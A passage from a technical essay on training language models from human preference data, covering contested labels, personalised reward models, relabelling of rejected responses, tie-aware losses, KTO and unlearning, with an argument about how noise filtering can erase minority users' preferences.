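| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| Mean and spread, 2023 loss | 0.549 | 0.573 | 53.3% | 57.4% |
| Mean and spread, 2025 loss | 0.615 | 0.582 | 66.4% | 68.4% |
| Predicted ratings | not tested | 0.648 | not tested | 65.9% |

On each dataset, the best new model scored about 0.16 higher than the best Bradley-Terry model, with almost no loss of accuracy. Models trained with the 2023 loss had also identified some contested pairs, but their accuracy fell sharply.

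An AUROC of 0.615 is still low for practical use. Suppose 11% of pairs are contested, as in MultiPref, and the model's scores for contested and uncontested pairs follow bell curves of equal width. If a developer flagged the 20% of pairs that looked most contested, they would catch about a third of the contested pairs, and five out of six flagged pairs would not be contested. Disagreement seems hard to detect in other settings too. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, soft-label models beat a simple word-frequency method at detecting it by only 0.01 to 0.08.

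What the developer does with a flagged pair also matters. Zhang and colleagues used their ratings model to find divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges responses. Of the 50 most divisive prompts, 21 had drawn both compliance and refusal from the models under test, and the judge preferred compliance every time. They recommend leaving such prompts out of general benchmarks, so that models aren't marked down for a defensible choice. Leaving contested pairs out of training has a more mixed effect for people who preferred the losing response. It stops training from pushing the model away from the brief answer, but it also removes the evidence that anyone wanted that answer.

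### Two labels from the same person

Shirali and colleagues use linked labels to correct DPO so that the model maximises the average reward across users. Standard DPO doesn't do this because the logistic function is curved. Suppose half of all users prefer A by 2 points on the Bradley-Terry scale and the other half are indifferent, so the average preference is 1 point. If every user preferred A by 1 point, they would choose it 73% of the time, but these users choose it only 69% of the time (the average of 88% and 50%). DPO therefore learns a gap of 0.80 points instead of 1.

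The correction takes account of how much users differ:

$$P(A \succ B) \approx \sigma(h) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\sigma''(h)\,V$$

Here h is the gap between the implicit rewards of A and B, and σ'' measures how sharply the logistic function bends at h. V is the variance between users in how much they prefer A, which the developer estimates from pairs of labels by the same person. In the theory α is 1, and setting it to 0 gives ordinary DPO. In the example V is 1, and the corrected loss is lowest when h is 1.03.

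The formula is an approximation that gets less accurate as users' preferences diverge. If half of users prefer A by 3 points and half prefer B by 1, the average preference for A is again 1 point, but DPO gives 0.45 and the corrected loss overshoots to 1.40.

Shirali and colleagues tested the correction only in a small simulation with 40 prompts, 40 possible responses arranged in a circle, and three types of user. The average reward was highest for two groups of responses on either side of the middle, but DPO preferred the middle. With the correction, training favoured those two groups, and values of α above 1 brought the result even closer to the average reward. People who feel strongly about the losing response gain the most from this method, because training no longer depends only on how many people prefer each response, although everyone still gets the same model.

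### Types of user and the worst-off group

With more labels per person, a developer can try to find out which users want similar things. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, start with one reward model for each of a fixed number of types and repeat two steps, a procedure known as expectation-maximisation:

1. Assign each user to the reward model that makes that user's labels most probable.
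2. Retrain each reward model on the labels of its own users.

The first step works poorly with one label per person. Suppose one reward model gives brief answers a 70% chance of winning and another gives them 30%. A single vote for a brief answer favours the first model by only 7 to 3. If the same person picks the brief answer in eight comparisons out of ten, the evidence favours the first model by (7/3)⁶, or about 160 to 1.

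The developer still has to decide what a single language model should write for all the types. Chakraborty and colleagues train it for whichever group is worst off:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{u}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. In each round, reinforcement learning raises the score of the group that currently has the lowest average. Suppose the seven users who like detail score Answer A at 1 and Answer B at 0, and the other three do the reverse. Without the penalty, training for the average would always produce A, while training for the worst-off group would produce each answer half the time, even if the split were 95 to 5. Training for the worst-off group would favor a medium-length answer that both groups scored at 0.6 over any mixture of A and B.

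Preference pairs determine only the differences between a group's scores, so they don't identify the worst-off group. Adding five points to all of one group's scores would fit its labels just as well but could change which group looks worst off. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted average of the groups' rewards ranks responses the same way for every set of scores that fits the data. Before applying the worst-off rule, a developer therefore has to choose a common zero point, for example by setting every group's average score for the reference model's responses to zero. This choice can determine which group training helps.

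The experiments used GPT-4 to simulate two types of users with opposite preferences. A single reward model trained on equal numbers of each type predicted 66.8% of one type's choices and 70.4% of the other's. When the first type outnumbered the second by ten to one, the model predicted 71.6% of the majority's choices and 42.0% of the minority's, which is worse than chance. Expectation-maximisation sorted all the users correctly by the fourth round.

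The researchers then trained language models and had GPT-4 compare each one's responses with those of the model before preference training. With a single reward model and a ten-to-one split, the win rate was 55.1% for the majority and 45.1% for the minority. Training for the worst-off group gave 57.5% and 60.0%. However, that method used an even split, so the fairer comparison is with a single reward model trained on the same split, which reached 56.0% and 52.0%. The test had only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points are hard to interpret.

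### A vector for each user

People don't always fall into a few types, and a separate reward model for each person would need far more labels than anyone provides. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, describe each user by a vector, a short list of numbers. One network, the encoder, reads a few comparisons that the user has answered and produces a probability distribution over possible vectors. The reward model takes a vector z along with the response, so the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

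$$P(A \succ B \mid x, z) = \sigma\big(r(x,A,z) - r(x,B,z)\big)$$

Training maximizes the probability of the user's other labels, with a penalty that keeps the distribution of vectors close to a fixed starting distribution. A new user only has to answer a few comparisons, and the model doesn't need retraining. This is the first of these methods that can rank the losing response higher for the people who prefer it. For example, a user who keeps choosing brief answers should get a vector under which brief answers score higher.

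Poddar and colleagues tested language models on simulated users, each of whom chose between responses by one of UltraFeedback's separate ratings, such as helpfulness or honesty. Given two to eight of a user's earlier choices, a reward model built on GPT-2 predicted 74.75% of choices with two types of user and 61.49% with four. Bradley-Terry models predicted 49.84% and 53.48%. With two types, the Bradley-Terry model could hardly have done better than 50%, because the researchers had removed every pair on which the types agreed, so any fixed ranking was right for one type and wrong for the other.

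The distribution over vectors also shows how uncertain the model is about a user, which helps it choose what to ask next. In simulated robot tasks, picking the most informative comparisons gave the same performance with half as many questions.

### Real users with few comparisons

Several later methods try to learn more from each user's few labels. *PerSPL* (2026) has the reward model label extra pairs on a user's behalf and also trains on those. *P-GenRM* (2026) groups earlier users into prototypes and draws on them when a new user has given little feedback. Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), introduced in *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026), learns how to adapt to a user. It represents each user's preferences as a weighted sum of two shared reward functions. During training, it repeatedly adjusts the weights to fit a few of one user's labels, tests them on that user's other labels,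 and changes the starting weights so that the next adjustment will work better. Users whose choices are hard to predict count for more in training.

Cai and colleagues tested several methods on two datasets from real people. PRISM had 1,287 users with about six conversations each, half of them available for adaptation. The other dataset had 40 annotators who compared summaries of Reddit posts, and each new user supplied 50 pairs. The table shows accuracy for people whose labels were not part of the main training. The Reddit figures come from training on 100 pairs from each earlier user.

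| Method | How it represents a user | PRISM | Reddit summaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley-Terry | Same scores for everyone | 64.2% | 67.8% |
| PAL | Mixture of prototypes | 61.4% | 65.9% |
| LoRe | Weights on shared reward functions | 63.1% | 68.6% |
| Variational preference learning | Learned vector | 64.0% | 67.7% |
| SynthesizeMe, fine-tuned | Written description of the person | 64.5% | 68.0% |
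| MRM | Weights with a learned starting point | 64.9% | 69.0% |

The large gains on simulated users nearly disappeared here. MRM scored 0.7 and 1.2 points above the reward model that ignores who is asking, and the other methods gained less or scored below it. A version of MRM built on a newer base model did slightly better, at 65.2% and 69.6%.

MRM was about 38% accurate for the tenth of PRISM users whose preferences it predicted worst. Most of the shortfall could be due to luck rather than the method failing a particular minority. If MRM's true accuracy were 65% for every user and each user had 15 test pairs, the worst tenth would still average about 43% by chance.

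Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, looked more directly at what the personal part of such models contributes. They split each user's weights into two parts:

$$w_u = \bar{w} + \delta_u$$

The model has one part that is the same for everyone and another that captures each user's deviation from it. The researchers fitted it to PRISM and to Community Alignment, another collection of real people's choices, using 200 users from the latter with a median of 225 pairs each. To measure what personalisation adds, they set all the deviations to zero, which changed accuracy on Community Alignment by less than a tenth of a percentage point. On both datasets, predicting one person's choices with another person's weights worked about as well as using their own.

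Adapting to 60 new users with 5, 10, 25 or 50 comparisons each never did better than giving them the shared weights. With five comparisons, it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points.

The method can find personal preferences when they are strong enough. On simulated users, who often chose opposite responses, personal weights predicted 91% of choices and a single shared set predicted 52%. When the researchers added an artificial preference to the numbers that represent PRISM's real responses, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. Eldagla and colleagues therefore don't conclude that real people lack individual tastes. Their model can use only the information in those numbers, which come from a reward model that had already learned from pooled preferences and may have dropped features on which people differ. Many of the conflicting labels also may not reflect lasting tastes, in which case no method could predict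 them from a person's earlier choices.

*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) reports similar evidence from a test of text generation. Giving each user another user's fitted parameters barely changed which responses the personalised reward models selected. The score for overlap with the user's real text changed by at most 0.0008.

A formatting mistake made some earlier results for real users look much better than they were. Eldagla and colleagues found that the published code for LoRe stored winning responses as plain text but losing responses as lists, so every losing response contained brackets and quotation marks. A model could use this punctuation to pick the winner without any information about the user. With the formatting fixed, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%.

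These findings matter for plans to give minorities a formal say. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) proposes fitting a reward model to each annotator, with a method such as LoRe, and using these models as members of a jury. If the personal parts of the models carry almost no information, the jurors will mostly cast the same vote, even those that represent supporters of the brief answer.

### A label from every type

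Shirali and colleagues also consider the richest data, in which one member of every user type labels every pair. They design a loss that uses only the pairs on which all types agree and, given enough data, recovers the average reward exactly.

To see why this works, write Δ_u for how much type u prefers A to B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, type u chooses A with probability σ(Δ_u) and B with probability σ(−Δ_u), and the ratio of these is e^(Δ_u). If the types choose independently, then

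$$\frac{P(\text{all choose } A)}{P(\text{all choose } B)} = \prod_u \frac{\sigma(\Delta_u)}{\sigma(-\Delta_u)} = e^{\sum_u \Delta_u}$$

The exponent is the average preference multiplied by the number of types. The loss is therefore zero except on unanimous pairs, where it is the DPO loss with the gap multiplied by the number of types.

In the earlier example, one group prefers A by 3 points and another of equal size prefers B by 1. Both choose A 25.6% of the time and both choose B 3.5% of the time. The ratio of these is 7.4, or e², and dividing the exponent by the number of groups gives the correct average preference for A, 1 point. The remaining 71% of pairs, where the groups disagree, go unused.

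The minority's preferences still affect the loss, even though its dissenting votes don't count. A group that strongly prefers B rarely votes for A, so unanimous votes for A are less common. But the method depends on people sometimes choosing the answer they like less, at a rate that varies with how strongly they feel. If the seven users always chose A and the three always chose B, the two groups would never agree, and this pair would contribute nothing to the loss.

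In the experiment on HH-RLHF with three simulated types of user, training on unanimous labels instead of pooled ones raised agreement with the average reward from 89.6% to 93.9% for the reward model and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. To get these labels, the researchers had the three types judge each pair repeatedly until they agreed. Simulated users can do this easily, but real annotators would soon lose patience or remember their earlier answers.

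Shirali and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a loss that uses pairs on which the types disagree cannot reach the best model for the average reward, even with unlimited data. The result applies when the loss is an average over pairs and depends on each pair's content only through the probabilities from the trained and reference models. It also requires more than three types, whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

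An example with three types shows part of the reason. The first two choosing A and the third choosing B is e^(Δ₁ + Δ₂ − Δ₃) times as likely as all three doing the opposite. That exponent combines their preferences differently from the average, and DPO represents each pair by a single gap, which can't match both combinations.

The share of pairs on which all types agree falls quickly as the number of types grows. If each of ten types independently chose A 70% of the time, all ten would agree on fewer than 3% of pairs.

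The theorem doesn't apply to separate reward models because they don't have to fit everyone's labels with one gap. Each type's reward model learns from all of that type's labels, including those on which the other types disagree. The developer then averages the scores. In the two-group example, the separate models would learn gaps of 3 and −1, which average to 1. The developer can relabel the pair so that A wins 73% of the time, the share that fits a gap of 1, and run ordinary DPO on the result.

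This uses all the data, but it requires a reward model for each type and a reliable way to tell which type an annotator belongs to. The weak results for real users suggest that identifying an annotator's type may be hard. The average can also underweight people who label carelessly. Suppose the three users who want the brief answer strongly prefer it but click the wrong button 30% of the time. Their reward model would learn a gap of only 0.85 in favour of B, and a careful group with a milder preference for A would outweigh them.

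## Putting rejected responses back to use

One UltraFeedback question asks what Ninette de Valois did professionally. Both responses say that she was a dancer and choreographer who founded the Royal Ballet in London, and GPT-4 gave both a score of 8.5. They differ only in wording, except that the winning response adds the line "Confidence: 95%". Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, use this pair as an example of a tie that a dataset records as a win. DPO still lowers the probability of the losing response in such a pair.

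Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025; a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who studied split votes) looked for this effect across a whole dataset in *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs*. They found that the average log-probability of held-out UltraFeedback losers scoring at least 5 out of 10 fell sharply after Qwen2-7B-Instruct was trained with DPO. However, 5 is a low bar for a good response, and the comparison covers only losers. DPO often makes both responses less likely, so the winners' probabilities may have fallen too.

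Developers disagree about how much this matters. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) says that good losing responses may not be a significant problem and concentrates on bad winning ones, which fits Pan and colleagues' finding that the winner's quality matters most. If a model can still write one good answer about Ninette de Valois, losing the other does almost no harm. But if it stops writing the brief bread answer, the three users who want that answer are worse off.

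### Turning one pair into two

Zhang, Liu and colleagues give the example of a pair scored 9 and 8 out of 10. Let these be the scores of bread answers A and B. Ordinary DPO on this pair alone leads to a model that always writes A and never B, although the judge thought them nearly equal. Their method relabels the pair instead:

1. Make two copies of the pair. Add an instruction to write a response with a score of 9 to one copy, and an instruction to write one with a score of 8 to the other.
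2. Give each response a new reward, −(g − r)², where g is the requested score and r is the response's own score.
3. In the copy that asks for a 9, A gets 0 and B gets −1, so A is the winner.
4. In the copy that asks for an 8, B gets 0 and A gets −1, so B is the winner.
5. Train on both copies with ordinary DPO. When people use the model, always ask for a 10.

At the start of training, the two copies push the model in opposite directions with equal weight. If the model ignored the requested score, the pushes would cancel, so it can lower the loss only by learning what distinguishes a response scored 9 from one scored 8. Ideally, it can then extrapolate to a 10, even if few responses in the data were that good.

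The scores also help when the winning response is poor. Suppose responses with scores of 9 and 1 each beat a response with a score of 0. Nothing in DPO's objective favours one winner over the other. With relabelling, the model learns that the poor winner is an example of a response that scores 1.

Two methods from 2023 had already told models how good their training examples were. SteerLM trained models to imitate responses labelled with ratings for attributes such as humour and toxicity, so that a user could later ask for the ratings they wanted. Chain of Hindsight put a worse and a better response into one training text, each after a word such as "bad" or "good", and later prompted the model for a good one. Both methods keep the loser as an example of what its label describes, but they rely on imitation, whereas relabelling adds a contrast in each direction.

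### How much relabelling helps

The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for response length. SPPO is a version of Gemma 2 already trained on UltraFeedback.

| Model | Before DPO | DPO | DPO on relabelled pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral (7B) | 19.7 | 18.8 | 26.0 |
| Qwen2 (7B) | 20.9 | 21.5 | 31.2 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 24.8 | 28.7 | 31.2 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 49.2 | 50.7 | 59.3 |
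| SPPO (9B) | 55.6 | 52.8 | 61.0 |

On Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts, ordinary DPO made three of the five models worse, while relabelling improved all five. The average over six academic tests changed much less. Relabelling scored within one point of DPO for every model, and slightly below it for Mistral.

Relabelling doubles the number of pairs, so Zhang, Liu and colleagues also tried relabelling only half of the dataset and dropping the rest. Qwen2 then scored 29.6, keeping most of its gain over DPO, but Gemma 2 scored 53.1, keeping only 2.4 points of its 8.6-point gain. This test is somewhat harsh because it also halves the number of different prompts, but it leaves unclear how much of Gemma 2's gain came from the extra training.

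The instruction to aim for a 10 accounts for another part of the gain. It raised the score of the Qwen2 model trained with ordinary DPO from 21.5 to 24.4. The relabelled model scored 31.2 when asked for a 10, 28.7 when asked for an 8 and 25.6 when asked for a 6, so it had learned to respond to the number. Even when asked for a 6, it scored higher than the ordinary DPO model did without the instruction.

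Good losers seem to contribute fairly little to these scores. When the researchers left out the copies in which a high-scoring loser becomes the winner, Qwen2 fell from 31.2 to 29.4. Leaving out the copies for low-scoring losers gave 31.8. Reusing good losers therefore explains about 2 of the 10 points that Qwen2 gained over DPO. However, AlpacaEval 2 rewards one strong response to each prompt, so it would barely measure whether the model can still write a second good one. The probabilities are more direct evidence, and losers with scores of 5 or more were only slightly less likely after training on relabelled pairs than before.

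This method depends on the judge scoring answers accurately. If the judge wrongly gives a good answer a 3, the model learns it as an example of a 3 and moves away from it when asked for a 10. The researchers compared two reward models as judges for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With the weaker judge, DPO scored 41.8. Adding only the winners' scores raised that to 44.7, and adding the reversed copies as well raised it to 48.2. With the stronger judge, adding the winners' scores alone raised the score from 42.3 to 48.7.

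A dataset that records only winners and losers has no scores, so the researchers trained a model with DPO and used its implicit rewards as scores. With these, Qwen2 reached 32.6, slightly higher than with GPT-4's scores. But the implicit rewards come from the same win-loss labels, so they would put B below A in the bread votes, where seven of the ten users preferred A.

### Asking for a reader instead of a score

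Score relabelling does little for a user who wants the brief bread answer. The model learns B as an example of an answer that scores 8, but the developer always asks for a 10. Unless the judge gives brief answers higher scores, the user would have to ask for a lower-scoring answer to get the one they prefer.

The same step works if the added instruction describes the reader:

| Added to the bread question | Winner | Loser |
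| --- | --- | --- |
| For a reader who wants detail | A | B |
| For a reader who wants brevity | B | A |

If all ten users had said what they wanted when they voted, the seven votes for A would come with the first instruction and the three for B with the second. The votes would no longer conflict, and the model could learn to write whichever answer suits the reader.

Anonymous votes do not justify this table, however. With scores, the relabelled pair is true by construction, because the judge did give B an 8. But the record "A beat B" is no evidence that B suits readers who want brevity. The developer needs to know that those readers would choose B, and that B did not lose for a reason that matters to everyone. If B wrongly explains why dough rests, relabelling it as the winner for readers who want brevity teaches the model to give them false answers.

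A safer instruction would describe the response rather than the reader. B has two sentences and A has four paragraphs, so B is the better response to "answer in two sentences", provided it is correct. Anyone can check the length by counting. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tried something close to this with scores for five attributes, including complexity and honesty. Their model won 56.6% of length-adjusted comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, against 53.7% for a strong method that used the same reward model. The test includes no users who want less complexity, so it doesn't show whether someone who asked for a simple answer would have liked the result.

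A model that follows requests for two-sentence answers helps the users who ask for them. It doesn't help the developer find out how many people want brief answers, or which people want them but never say so. That information has to come from the users, through their stated purposes, their repeated choices or the user vectors that some reward models learn.

### Guessing the reader from the pair

A developer without such records can ask a model to guess. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (2025), a language model reads the prompt and both responses, then describes, for each response, a user who would prefer it. Each description follows a fixed form that gives an attribute of the user and explains the preference. For the bread pair, one description might be that the user is in the middle of cooking and prefers a quick answer. To limit stereotyping, the researchers ask for broad traits such as information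 needs, interests and personality, and avoid attributes such as race.

This method assumes that some user would like the rejected response, B. If B lost because it was wrong, or won one vote through a misclick, the model will still try to describe someone who would like it.

Pitis and colleagues' test on real votes suggests that such guesses add little. The contexts GPT-4 guessed improved their reward model's accuracy by less than one percentage point unless GPT-4 also saw which response had won. *Whose Boat Does it Float?* writes its descriptions with the winner already known.

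Written reasons could be a better source, because they come from the person who chose. An annotator who writes "too long for a quick question" states the condition directly. NVIDIA's annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference wrote such notes, but a reason for choosing A seldom describes the people who would choose B. The useful reasons would come from the dissenting annotators, but the developers removed those annotators' scores.

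Occasional random errors in the guesses would do limited harm. Suppose a developer swaps the two reader descriptions in 10% of pairs like the bread one. The reader who wants brevity still prefers B in the other 90%, so the model still learns to be brief for that reader. Guesses that are wrong in the same way every time are much worse. If the model always describes people who like short answers as beginners, the trained model will give short answers to beginners, including those who would rather have the four paragraphs.

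### Other ways to reuse a loser

Developers have several other options, but each needs something that an ordinary preference pair lacks. How much a model can learn from the losing response, and what it learns, depends largely on who supplies that response.

| Method | What someone has to add | What it gives information about |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relabelling by score | A score for each response | Quality, by the judge's standard |
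| Relabelling by reader | Who wanted which response, or why | People |
| Tie-aware loss | A mark on pairs that are ties | Quality if the tie comes from close scores, a person's view if that person declared it |
| Separate verdicts | "Good" or "bad" for each response | What the person or model giving the verdict accepts |
| Editing | A corrected version of the loser | Quality, and where the fault was |
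| Selective unlearning | Rewards for responses or single words | Quality, by the reward model's standard |

### Losses that accept ties

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, replace the Bradley-Terry model with two older models that allow for ties. One of them, by Rao and Kupper, dates from 1967 and assumes that a judge can't notice very small differences. With d for the gap between the implicit rewards of A and B, it gives

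$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(d-\alpha), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 1 - \sigma(d-\alpha) - \sigma(-d-\alpha)$$

where α sets how large a gap has to be before people usually notice it. Chen and colleagues use an α of about 1.1, so two equally good responses tie half the time and each wins a quarter of the time.

On a pair marked as a tie, training pushes the gap d towards zero. If the model puts A ahead of B by 1 point, a step makes A less likely and B more likely, with a weight of 0.37. If the dataset had recorded A as the winner, ordinary DPO would have pushed the two further apart with a weight of 0.27. When d is zero, the tie causes no change, whereas DPO would still push the loser down.

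Chen and colleagues tested this mainly on translation. A model wrote 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic measure scored them. The best and worst translations served as a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores served as a tie. When they added the ties to ordinary DPO training, with the slightly higher-scoring translation as the winner, the trained model's translations got worse. With the tie-aware losses, quality stayed about as high as with DPO on the clear pairs alone, and the trained model stayed closer to the reference model.

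Training on ties also taught the model to recognise them. On new Chinese-English pairs at a beta of 0.1, a model trained with DPO on clear pairs identified 33% of the ties, while one trained with the Rao-Kupper loss on both clear pairs and ties identified 72%. Accuracy on clear pairs dropped from 87% to 75%.

Guo and colleagues use the same 1967 model with an α of 0.5 and include ties judged by people as well as ties based on scores. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a Mistral model trained with their loss and 17% ties predicted 78.5% of held-out preferences. DPO reached 76.3% on the same data, with ties recorded as wins, and 77.5% when the training data contained no ties. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, training with their loss and 20% ties from UltraFeedback gave a score of 5.96, compared with 5.94 for DPO without ties. Treating ties as ties is therefore clearly better than recording them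 as wins, but only slightly better than discarding them.

When an Arena user marks a tie, that person had no preference, which is a reason to keep both responses. But a tie that a developer creates from five votes for A and five for B may hide strong disagreement, and the loss treats both kinds of tie the same way. A seven-to-three vote isn't recorded as a tie, so the brief bread answer still loses.

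### A separate verdict on each response

Kahneman-Tversky optimization, or KTO, needs no pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on prospect theory, which describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. Each training example is one response with a verdict of good or bad. In the notation used for DPO, write

$$s = \sigma\big(\beta(\log \rho - z_0)\big)$$

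where ρ is the same probability ratio as in DPO and z₀ is a baseline for how far the model has moved on average. The loss is λ_D(1 − s) for a good response and λ_U s for a bad one. The two λ settings control how much each kind of verdict counts, which helps when, as *SLIME* (2026) points out, one kind is much rarer than the other.

KTO can raise the probability of both bread answers at once. Suppose eight of the ten users say B is acceptable and two say it isn't. With both λ settings at 1, the total loss for B is 8(1 − s) + 2s, or 8 − 6s, which falls as B becomes more likely. Seven of the ten users might still prefer A, but these labels don't record comparisons between answers.

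This advantage disappears if the developer converts preference pairs into verdicts by labeling every winner good and every loser bad. The bread votes then give B three good verdicts and seven bad ones. The total loss is 3(1 − s) + 7s, or 3 + 4s, which is lowest when s is zero. Ordinary DPO stops at a gap of 0.85 on the same votes, but this loss keeps pushing against B.

Ethayarajh and colleagues regard this pull towards the majority as a strength. They prove that DPO can leave the minority's response more likely than the majority's if the reference model gives it a much higher probability, as in the earlier example where the reference model writes B nine times as often as A. A KTO update still makes the majority's response relatively more likely in that case. They also argue that KTO tends to give noisy data little weight. The size of a step is proportional to s(1 − s), so when s has fallen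 to 0.02, a good verdict on B has a weight of only about 0.02. DPO would give an equally unlikely label a weight of 0.98. As with the noise corrections, this helps only if the surprising labels are mistakes.

*SLIME* describes KTO as matching or beating methods that use pairs. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, though, KTO predicted held-out preferences less accurately than DPO on all four datasets, by 0.7 to 2.7 points. Those datasets began as comparisons, so the experiments don't test KTO on responses judged separately, the kind of data it suits best.

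KTO still trains one model for everyone. When λ_D and λ_U are equal, a response becomes more likely if more than half of its verdicts are good. In general, the share of good verdicts has to exceed λ_U/(λ_D + λ_U), so setting λ_D to twice λ_U lowers the threshold to a third. A developer could use this to keep responses that only a minority finds acceptable, but they would also keep more responses that most people reject.

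### Correcting a loser or unlearning part of it

If a losing response is mostly good, someone can correct it. Suppose B says that dough rests so that the yeast can die. An editor changes the reason to say that the gluten relaxes, and leaves the rest alone. The corrected text becomes the winner and B stays the loser. Both are brief and match in length and style, so the contrast isolates the error. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, includes a related step in which a model criticises and rewrites its own harmful responses, then learns to imitate the rewritten versions.

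Such close pairs increase the risk of likelihood displacement under DPO, so training the model to imitate the corrected text may be safer. Editing also works only when the response has a real fault. If B is correct and lost only because most people like detail, an editor who tries to make it win will add detail, and the result will no longer suit the other three users.

Unlearning instead removes what is wrong, by training a model to make particular texts less likely without giving it a better text to write. The term comes from work on deleting private data from trained models. *Not Everything is All You Need* (2024) applies unlearning to the faulty words of a losing response. A reward model estimates how likely each word is to need revision, and the loss includes only words above a threshold. In the incorrect version of B, those would ideally be the words about the yeast dying.

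Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment*, asked which losers are worth unlearning at all. They estimate the effect of unlearning one response on J, the average reward of the model's responses, as

$$\Delta J \approx -\frac{\omega}{2}\, \nabla_\theta J \cdot g_l$$

where ω is how strongly the model unlearns the response and g_l, as before, is the direction that makes the loser more likely. If that direction also raises the average reward, unlearning the loser lowers it.

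The researchers formed 150 random groups of 32 losing responses and compared how unlearning each group affected a Llama 2 model. Some groups improved it and others made it worse. To find out why, they gave every word a reward score and counted how many scored below the dataset's average. On SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, unlearning mostly helped when more than 60% of the words in a group had below-average rewards. Below that share it mostly did harm, presumably because the model also unlearned much that was good.

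The method starts with the rejected responses whose removal should raise the reward most, adds more in rounds, and gives each a weight. The table shows the average reward of the models' responses, as scored by a separate reward model. Higher is better.

| Training | UltraFeedback, Llama 3 | SafeRLHF, Llama 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before unlearning | −5.0 | −20.4 |
| Unlearning every loser in the set | −4.8 | −19.1 |
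| Unlearning selected losers | 1.1 | −16.0 |
| DPO | −0.3 | −8.1 |

Selection made a large difference in both cases, though DPO did far better on the safety data, where it also had winners to learn from. Unusually, the researchers first trained the models on a mixture of mostly losers and then had them unlearn some of the same responses, so the gains may be smaller for a model that never imitated those losers. On UltraFeedback, selective unlearning also raised the Llama 3 model's perplexity from 3.9 to 9.4.

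Selective unlearning would probably spare a correct, brief bread answer if the reward model scored each sentence for accuracy. But most reward models learn from pooled preferences. If the seven users who want detail trained the reward model to score short answers low, it could give low rewards to every word of B, and the method would then select B for unlearning.

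## When treating the loser as noise erases legitimate users

A model can stop writing the brief bread answer even if nobody decided that the three users who want it don't matter. A developer may discard their votes as mistakes, or train the model to unlearn the answer because a reward model scored it low, and think of either step as cleaning the data. But if those users meant what they chose, either step removes their influence on how the model answers.

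Erasing a group here means removing its influence on how the model behaves. One way to check for this is to ask whether the trained model would have been the same if the group had labelled differently. A majority vote of all ten users erases the three who chose Answer B, because seven to three and ten to none both become "A beat B". When training uses all ten labels, the three users are outvoted but not erased. Answer A still scores higher, but their labels keep the gap at 0.85.

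The argument that noise treatment erases legitimate users has four premises:

1. Some users prefer the losing response and would still prefer it on careful judgement.
2. Their preference deserves some weight in how the model behaves.
3. Treating their labels as noise removes that weight.
4. The model then serves them worse, and they can't easily correct this themselves.

### The preference may not be real

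Ghafouri and colleagues object that many labels express no preference, so the three votes may not reflect what anyone actually prefers. They don't think a few bad annotators explain this. In the PluriHarms data, the typical annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on 37% of the similar pairs they rated.

However, labels from users with no preference fall on both sides. Suppose four of the ten users don't care and toss a coin, and two land on each answer. Without them, the vote is five to one for the detailed answer, so the minority shrinks from 30% to 17%. A developer who treated all three votes for the brief answer as noise would remove one real preference and keep two coin tosses for the detailed answer.

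Random noise also wouldn't differ systematically between groups of people. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five responses to gender-related prompts. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These figures come from a regression on ordered ratings, so they probably describe odds, not points on the scale. The groups may also have understood the scale differently, which would create a stable difference in ratings without a difference in taste.

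They also report that raters disagreed in 85% of cases, but this figure is less informative because it counts any difference on a five-point scale. Three people picking at random would differ 96% of the time.

Preferences seem to vary most where one would expect real differences. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people to rate the importance of various qualities in a language model from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. Alignment with values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26. Each person answered only once, so some of that spread could come from people with no settled view.

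So the objection reduces the estimated number of real dissenters but doesn't show that there are none. A developer can measure how many remain by asking the same people twice.

### The preference may be for something false or harmful

Someone may reliably choose the answer that says antibiotics cure colds, or the one that explains how to hurt a neighbour. Shirali and colleagues accept that a broadly shared notion of truth or safety can matter more than catering to individuals. Chua and colleagues found that people often accept several answers to one prompt, but they don't claim that every losing response is valid. They object that a single ranking can't separate valid losing responses from invalid ones.

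I think that complaint is the right reply, and it goes further than they take it.

The decision to overrule a preference should depend on what the preference is for, but filtering it out as noise depends only on how many people share it. A filter that discards rare labels would discard a vote for brevity along with a vote for the antibiotics myth, and it would keep the myth if most annotators believed it.

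Whether a preference deserves weight depends mostly on whether the person would keep it after learning the relevant facts, and on who would be harmed if they got what they want. The three bread users know about anything they give up, and nobody else has to read their answer. Most people who learned that antibiotics don't work on colds would stop wanting the answer that recommends them. The instructions would harm the neighbour, however firmly the user wanted them.

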